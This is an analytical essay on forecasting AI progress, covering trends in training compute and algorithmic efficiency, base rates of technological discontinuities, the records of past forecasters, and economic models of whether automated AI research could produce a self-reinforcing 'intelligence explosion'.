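Growth in the largest training runs stopped almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten if the trend had continued. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

The pause was also misleading because AlphaGo Zero was unusual. Most of its computation went into playing games against itself to produce training data, which few other systems needed to do. The record began to rise again once language models had caught up. GPT-4, which came less than three years after GPT-3, used about 70 times as much computation.

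The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. That is about 2,500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used, so training compute doubled roughly every eight months. If it had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 170-million-fold over the same period, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 70,000.

Slower trends fared much better. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming fourfold or fivefold growth a year, Epoch gets 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, whose actual training compute is estimated at 2 × 10²⁵. But Epoch chose those rates after GPT-4 came out. The data available when GPT-3 appeared could have justified anything from about threefold to sevenfold growth a year, which gives roughly 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That range includes the estimate for GPT-4, but its top is almost nine times its bottom.

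### Whether algorithms also broke from their trend

Algorithms were improving long before the boom in neural networks. In 2013 Katja Grace compared hardware and software progress over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her conclusion that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, and that progress was fairly smooth from year to year. Grace thought her figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the fields that improve quickly.

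Progress in neural networks looks faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, making algorithms roughly 2.8 times as efficient each year. The estimate was very uncertain, with halving times ranging from 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold.

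These figures don't establish a break, because Grace and Ho studied different tasks and nobody has a continuous series for one task that covers both periods. There is also a problem with how researchers measure efficiency. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from whatever improvement extra computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual assumption as

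C = A × T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. A is then simply C divided by T. If a test's questions leak into the training data and scores rise, the formula attributes the gain to better algorithms.

It also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models and removing later inventions one at a time. Most inventions saved less than half of the computation. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even allowing for untested methods, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over the period.

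They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older network it replaced in language work. Among small models, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They accounted for most of the missing gain by extrapolating this growing advantage to the size of real models in 2023 and adding a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 29 million adjustable parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

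If they are right, extra spending can look like progress in algorithms. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM triples whenever training compute grows a hundredfold, which took a little over three years at the growth rate of the 2010s. Even if nobody invented anything after the transformer, algorithms would then seem to improve by 40 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first transformer. The break in spending could therefore have produced an apparent break in algorithmic efficiency.

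### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the estimates are uncertain and partly because they measure different things.

Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a different method, also based on image recognition, showed a halving every nine months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. For models that anyone can download, they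 attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms, though this figure depends strongly on the score chosen.

| What the estimate compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 times |
| Training compute for a fixed image-recognition score (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Training compute for fixed accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
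| Cost of running downloadable models at a fixed science score, without hardware gains (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Training compute for modern AI models (*From AGI to ASI*) | About 6 times |
| Price of a fixed test score, with hardware gains (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times |

Much larger figures can come from comparing the first model to reach some level with the cheapest model that matches it a year later. The first model's developer was trying to reach that level at all, not to do so cheaply. Later developers know it is possible and can train their models on the first model's answers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, while computation accounts for most of the progress at the frontier. A high rate of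 catching up is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve.

Newer models can also compute for longer before they answer. If a researcher counts only training compute, a higher score gained this way looks like more efficient training.

About threefold a year is the most reasonable figure for forecasting ordinary progress in training methods, since the training estimate of Ho and colleagues and the adjusted running-cost estimate roughly agree on it. Neither estimate shows the rate rising over time, but their ranges are so wide that the rate could have doubled without being detected.

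Multiplying the separate trends together is also risky. *From AGI to ASI* combines annual gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms into roughly tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". If the benefit of new algorithms depends on ever larger training runs, a slowdown in spending would reduce the gains from algorithms as well as those from investment.

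The same dependence could hold back a sudden leap in algorithms, such as one produced by automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing until training compute grows too. But researchers may have found methods that favour large models simply because they needed such methods as budgets grew. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods and find larger gains without more compute.

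## How forecasters scored, and how often trends jump

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often trends break, because people remember the dramatic ones. Some researchers have therefore counted jumps across many technologies to find a base rate, meaning how often such jumps happen. Others have scored old forecasts.

### Counting jumps in years of progress

The largest count of jumps in trends is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It measured each jump as the number of years the old trend would have taken to reach the new level, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

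They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, 15 had a large one and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

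Twelve out of 38 is 32 percent, but the rate of jumps for technology in general is probably lower. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions by asking people online for examples of abrupt progress, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of graphs with sudden rises. The researchers were looking for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing cases, so they regard their rate as a loose upper bound.

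Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind, and judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had shown a big jump. He relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgment, not on data series. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8 percent. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and found large robust jumps in three, but that sample is too small to settle the rate. Sempere and AI Impacts both put the chance of a large robust jump in an average trend at roughly 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent per decade.

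This figure is hard to apply to computing, because a year of progress is a much larger increase in a fast trend than in a slow one. Before the printing press, book production in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years, so a jump of a century meant roughly twice as many books. In a trend that doubles every two years, a century is 50 doublings, or a factor of about a million billion. The first atomic bombs were about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 7,000 years. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a jump of the same size there would count as only 22 years.

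A commenter on Sempere's estimate made a similar calculation for AI. If a secret government project spent a trillion dollars on a model when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, it would be spending ten thousand times as much. With the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018, that would put the project less than four years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it as a jump. The low base rate therefore doesn't rule out leaps in computing that most people would call enormous.

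### Which trends jumped

The trends closest to computing were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once, and the trend was so regular that a rating four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was based on just two years of contest results. A combined measure of how much information communication systems could carry, and how far, rose steadily from 1840 to 2015.

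Whether a jump appears can depend on the exact measure. The 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

Grace also found that measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, jumped more often than other measures, with an average of 4.6 jumps per trend compared with 0.7. One likely reason is that a designer can push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun shot about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Such trade-offs affect price-performance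 less because it includes the cost.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace points out that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, and that anyone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

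The survey also gives evidence about lasting changes in growth, which matter more here than one-time jumps. Grace noticed that the growth rate had changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press.

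Of the 20 trends with a jump, 14 also changed pace at the time of a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured jumps. When growth speeds up and the records are years apart, the first new record is already well above the old trend line, so it counts as a jump even if progress was continuous.

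The faster growth did not always last. The first Egyptian pyramid was a large jump, and within about a century the height record rose from 13 metres to 146.5 metres, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

In the survey, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships followed a curve much like von Foerster's population formula. The curve had a singularity in the late 1860s, when it implied infinitely large ships. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it, appeared within a decade or two of that date. It was about 400 years early compared with steady growth, but only 11 to 13 years early compared with the accelerating curve. The ship ran at a loss, and apparently no one built a larger one for forty years. The acceleration was real, but it ended before the date the curve implied.

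Another commenter on Sempere's estimate objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, a researcher can make almost any event look gradual, including the spread of the coronavirus. Most people, the commenter said, care about whether they had time to react. That is a fair objection to using such counts for planning, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether a particular doubling time became shorter.

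### How far trend lines miss

Forecasters need to know how far ordinary progress strays from its trend line, as well as how often trends jump. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. For every possible starting date, they estimated the yearly rate of improvement from the six years of data up to that date and extended it for up to 20 years. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

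Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year it falls by the average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, then the average squared error is about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it becomes the larger one when a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it. The real errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks added up faster. Farmer and Lafond revised the model to allow for this.

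Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Over longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend lines predicted. If lasting accelerations were common, it should have been faster. The data include several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless.

This evidence is an imperfect guide to computing because most of the technologies are chemicals and only four are electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the selection may make extrapolation look more accurate than it was.

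Their figures for the transistor show how far costs can stray from a steady trend by chance. The transistor's cost fell by about 39 percent a year, halving every 17 months. With 38 years of data, the revised model predicts a further 150-fold fall over ten years, with a 95 percent range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. A cost one-tenth of the forecast after a decade, equivalent to being about four and a half years ahead of schedule, would therefore be near the edge of normal variation.

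The same model gives an idea of how long someone would need to watch before being sure that progress had sped up:

| Lasting increase in the transistor's rate of improvement | When its cost would leave the 95 percent range |
|---|---|
| Twice as fast | After about one year |
| 50 percent faster | After eight or nine years |
| 25 percent faster | Not within 20 years |

This test uses only the latest cost, and one that used every yearly change would do somewhat better. Even so, while a dramatic breakout would be obvious almost at once, a modest one could last for decades without anyone being able to prove it from costs alone.

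### Experts against extrapolation

Experts have often forecast less accurately than trend lines, even though they know things that a trend line leaves out. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts find many of them inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the real value too often falling outside the range the experts gave.

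*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reaches a similar conclusion about the forecasts of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. It suggests that the magazine probably paid too much attention to new science, and that people looking for breakthroughs should watch for components that are already improving quickly, as chips have for decades.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They made the statistical forecasts from the data available at various past dates. These forecasts were closer on average than the experts', and actual costs fell inside their ranges more often. For costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

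But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, the opposite of the slight bias that Farmer and Lafond found. Verdolini and her coauthors think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. The break in training compute also began when people decided to spend more, and no one can predict such a decision by extending a trend line. The same policies affected many of the six technologies at once, though, so they are not independent cases.

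### The record on AI

The best-known attempt to score AI forecasters is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the forecaster was writing. They also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace later traced the second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

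Such collections also contain fewer independent opinions than they seem to. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in a similar collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of the same circle tend to share assumptions, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

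His history also places the greatest optimism about AI between 1956 and about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one narrow job such as checking orders for computers. This weakens the common story that AI researchers promise thinking machines in every decade. Some early forecasts were also too vague to be proved wrong. John McCarthy, who helped to found the field, said in 1977 that the work would take "five to 500 years".

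Surveys avoid the problem of selecting only the boldest predictions. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, a majority expected machines with adult human intelligence within 50 years. No such machines appeared in that time, so the majority was too optimistic, while those who expected a longer wait have not been wrong so far. The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005.

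Later surveys asked about acceleration directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reported a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Two thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10 percent said the first half. But their careers had typically lasted only six years, and steady exponential growth also feels faster in the second half, because each year adds more than the last.

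The median researcher in the same survey gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Nobody can score these answers yet, because they depend on machines that don't exist.

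The expected date is less stable than the surveys' size suggests. In the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast gave such machines an even chance of existing by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Forecasts that change this much in a year are a weak basis for predicting when a trend will break.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it a 2.3 percent chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who has published influential forecasts of AI progress, said in early 2026 that her predictions about software engineering from only weeks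 earlier already looked too cautious.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, instead overestimated the pace of progress. It assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would double faster and faster, until AI systems took over AI research in 2027. In early 2026, members of the team graded the scenario's measurable predictions and found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

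Progress can be slower than the scenario and still be very fast, and a grade this early barely tests the assumption about doubling times. Suppose that one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15 percent less time than the last. After a year there would be 3.7 doublings, compared with three if the doubling time had stayed at four months. A forecaster could easily miss by that much for other reasons. After two years there would be about 14 doublings, compared with six, so the second year is a much harder test of such a forecast than the first.

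AI reached a fixed level of ability sooner than the Olympiad forecasters expected. Forecasters can make this error on a steady trend by misjudging its slope, so it is not evidence that progress left its earlier trend.

### Do past failures discredit the next prediction?

A sceptic might reason that experts have predicted a breakout for six decades and been wrong each time, so the next prediction will be wrong too. A simple rule for updating probabilities shows how much of this holds up:

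odds after hearing the prediction = odds before × (chance of hearing it if a breakout is coming ÷ chance of hearing it if none is coming)

If experts predict a breakout in every decade regardless of what follows, both chances in the brackets are 1, and the prediction doesn't change the odds. Repeated failed predictions are a good reason to ignore a new one, but that means going back to the base rate, which is not zero. A break can also happen when no prominent forecaster expects it. None of the well-known forecasters had predicted that spending on training compute would take off around 2010.

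The oldest method for estimating such a base rate comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed that an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period, and that before any evidence every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has happened s times in n periods, its chance in the next one is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no breakouts in six decades, the chance of one in the next decade is 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Counting sixty single years instead gives 14 percent for the next ten years, so the choice of period makes little difference. The starting assumption matters more. Another standard assumption, under which very small and very large chances are more likely, gives 1 in 14, or about 7 percent.

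The estimate of how often trends jump depends most on which cases count as alike. Growth in the transistor count on leading chips has not sped up in the six decades since Moore's first paper. But the cost of computation began to fall faster around 1985, chip prices did the same around 1995, and training compute began to grow faster around 2010.

| What counts as a similar case | Breaks so far | Laplace's estimate for the next decade |
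|---|---|---|
| Transistor count on leading chips, by decade | 0 in 6 | 1 in 8 |
| Training compute, by decade | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| Cost of computation since 1900, by decade | 2 in 12 (the 1940s and 1980s) | 3 in 14 |
| Any of these measures or chip prices, by decade | 3 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| Decades in which machines did all the research | 0 in 0 | 1 in 2 |

The estimates range from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2, although they all come from the same history. The fourth row is high partly because it counts a break in any measure, and someone who follows enough measures will nearly always find one that has just sped up. It also counts accelerations that later faded. For a single measure chosen in advance, an estimate between 1 in 8 and 1 in 4 is more reasonable. That estimate still covers any clear acceleration, including one that only raises growth to a new steady rate. A prediction that growth will keep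 speeding up is much stronger, and the computing record since 1965 contains no example of such growth.

Good's argument depends on the last row, which has no past cases, so the formula's answer of 1 in 2 is simply Laplace's starting assumption. Someone who thinks fully automated research would be much like past computer-aided design can use the first row, since better design tools never made transistor counts grow faster. Anyone who considers it a new situation needs evidence about how research speeds up as machines take over more of it.

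## What a self-reinforcing speed-up should look like in the data

Good, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky all expected better machines to speed up research, but none of them measured how quickly research gets harder. Economists have a short equation that includes both effects. We can use it to work out when progress would become self-reinforcing, and which patterns in the data would distinguish that from the effects of a single invention, a bigger budget or a flawed test.

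### The research equation

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this kind in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies.

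When people do the research, R grows for outside reasons such as larger budgets. Progress is steady when the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

For example, research effort on chips doubled about every ten years while transistor density doubled about every two, so λ/β was about 5. The equation implies that the trend would have flattened if the number of researchers had stayed fixed.

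### When machines do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that R rises in proportion to A. This could happen if better algorithms let the same computers run more copies of an artificial researcher. If R = cA, where c is a constant, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, slows down if it is smaller and stays constant if the two are equal. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

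| Doubling | Months if β = 0.7 | Months if β = 1 | Months if β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |
| Total for ten doublings | 56 | 120 | 363 |

If β is 0.7, each doubling takes 81 percent as long as the one before. An infinite number of doublings would then take about 64 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, as the 1960 population formula did. If β is 1.3, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, and after 64 months the technology has improved only about 14-fold.

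The acceleration is easy to miss at first. With β at 0.7, A is only 1.2 times as high after two years as it would be with steady yearly doubling, and twice as high after three. The ratio then grows to about 6 after four years and more than 300 after five.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the same condition with an imaginary laboratory. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after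 eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

Eth and Davidson summarise this as r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. It equals λ/β, and progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1.

Rising difficulty therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Chip research kept getting harder, yet r for chips was about 5. If the amount of chip research had doubled every time density did, and λ were 1, each doubling of density would have taken 43 percent less time than the last. That speed-up didn't happen because better chips never brought a proportional increase in chip research.

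Progress can also be very fast for a while if r is below 1, because switching to artificial researchers might add a great deal of research at once. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Someone who saw only that year's data could easily mistake this slowing progress for a self-sustaining acceleration.

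### Estimates of the return to research

Because r depends on how progress responds to research, researchers can estimate it from the record of human work, before machines take over. Forethought collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning under many constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
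| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the field in this list most relevant to modern AI. Its central estimate corresponds to β = 0.7 in the earlier table, but its range includes values above and below 1. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough because it compares a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

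They put r for AI software at 1 to 4, higher than the image-recognition estimate, because efficiency figures miss some gains, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They chose the size of that adjustment by judgement. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing, so their best guess allows progress either to fizzle out or to keep accelerating. Another weakness is that the image-recognition estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one.

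In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues give a simpler, rough estimate. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research input also roughly triples, r is 1, exactly the threshold for a self-reinforcing speed-up.

### The work that machines can't speed up

The equation treats research as one kind of work, which AI can either do or not do. In practice AI will probably do some tasks long before others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction p of the original work becomes s times as fast, then

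overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI takes over 90 percent of the work, the whole job can become at most ten times as fast, the same limit as for computer-aided chip design with a tenth of the work left to people. Doing the automated part ten times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes the job 9.2 times as fast. Automating 99 percent of the work raises the limit to a hundredfold.

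This assumes that every project needs the remaining human work in a fixed proportion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a more general limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, total research capacity can exceed that of the human researchers alone by at most a factor of

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the speed-up is limited to Amdahl's tenfold if σ is 0, meaning no substitution is possible. The limit rises to a hundredfold if σ is 0.5, and disappears as σ approaches 1. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to the possible speed-up unless σ is also known.

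Under the strict version, automating the first half of the work can at most double the speed of progress, while going from 90 to 99 percent automation can increase it another tenfold. Progress could therefore stay close to its old trend through most of the automation and speed up sharply near the end.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so a million artificial researchers would still have to share the available chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

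How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a year, and its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If it can learn what it needs from models no better than before, each experiment needs half as much computing and the company can run 200. But if experiments are informative only when they are close to the scale of the best current models, it has to use the gain to train better models in each experiment, and still runs 100.

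Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite results under two such assumptions. In their basic model, computing power and researchers were strong substitutes, so more research effort could make up for a fixed supply of chips. When they accounted for the growing computing needs of frontier experiments, σ was about 0, so extra researchers would add little without more chips. Their data on wages and research computing were too limited to show which assumption is right.

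Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider an intermediate case in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and thinking for one third:

R = (computing power)^(2/3) × (thinking)^(1/3)

Doubling the number of artificial researchers on the same chips then raises R by only 26 percent. According to a summary of the article, this divides the return to research by about three, leaving it below 1, so progress would slow down.

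Forethought gives several reasons why the shortage might be less severe. Small experiments can help predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Artificial researchers could also find mistakes before running an experiment, stop unpromising ones early and work more on improvements that need little training. Eth and Davidson also give a reason to expect a tighter limit. As hardware grew, researchers could look for better algorithms at scales nobody had tried before, and the easiest ideas at each new scale may have supplied much of the past progress. Fixed hardware would end that source of progress.

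A shortage of computing power might end an acceleration without preventing its start. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that if experiments and insight can't easily replace each other, progress could speed up only until chips became the bottleneck. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how far the acceleration could go before then.

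Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. A developer whose algorithms became 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to make the model ten times as large. Eth and Davidson therefore think training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. The explosion would require each run to be shorter than the last. Otherwise progress would settle at a new steady rate, as it would if limited by the fixed physical steps in chip-making.

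Even people who take an explosion seriously expect limits on its speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with a fixed supply of chips. The results suggest that progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as its recent pace and might be more than ten times as fast, but could not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

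### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by dividing it into three links. Algorithmic progress becomes self-sustaining if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI combines from many tests. They estimate from the relationship between scores and training compute that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in training compute would, which may not be true if the newest algorithms work best in large models.

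If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points also double research effort. That requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

No study has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. On that basis, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort only about 1.5-fold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

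The estimate could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's work, which is only one part of research effort. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the current effect would be above 15 percent a point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they cite an estimate of tenfold that counts improvements at every stage of development. If research input still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point. The same 9 percent would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. It is reasonable to doubt that the loop had reached the threshold, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

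A second estimate comes from how companies divide their research budgets. If they spend those budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research depends on the share spent running AI systems as researchers and on how much one ECI point improves each system. Older studies imply that a point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. At the upper end of that range, the loop would reach the 15 percent threshold only when about half of all research spending went to running these systems. At the lower end, nearly all research spending would have to go to running them.

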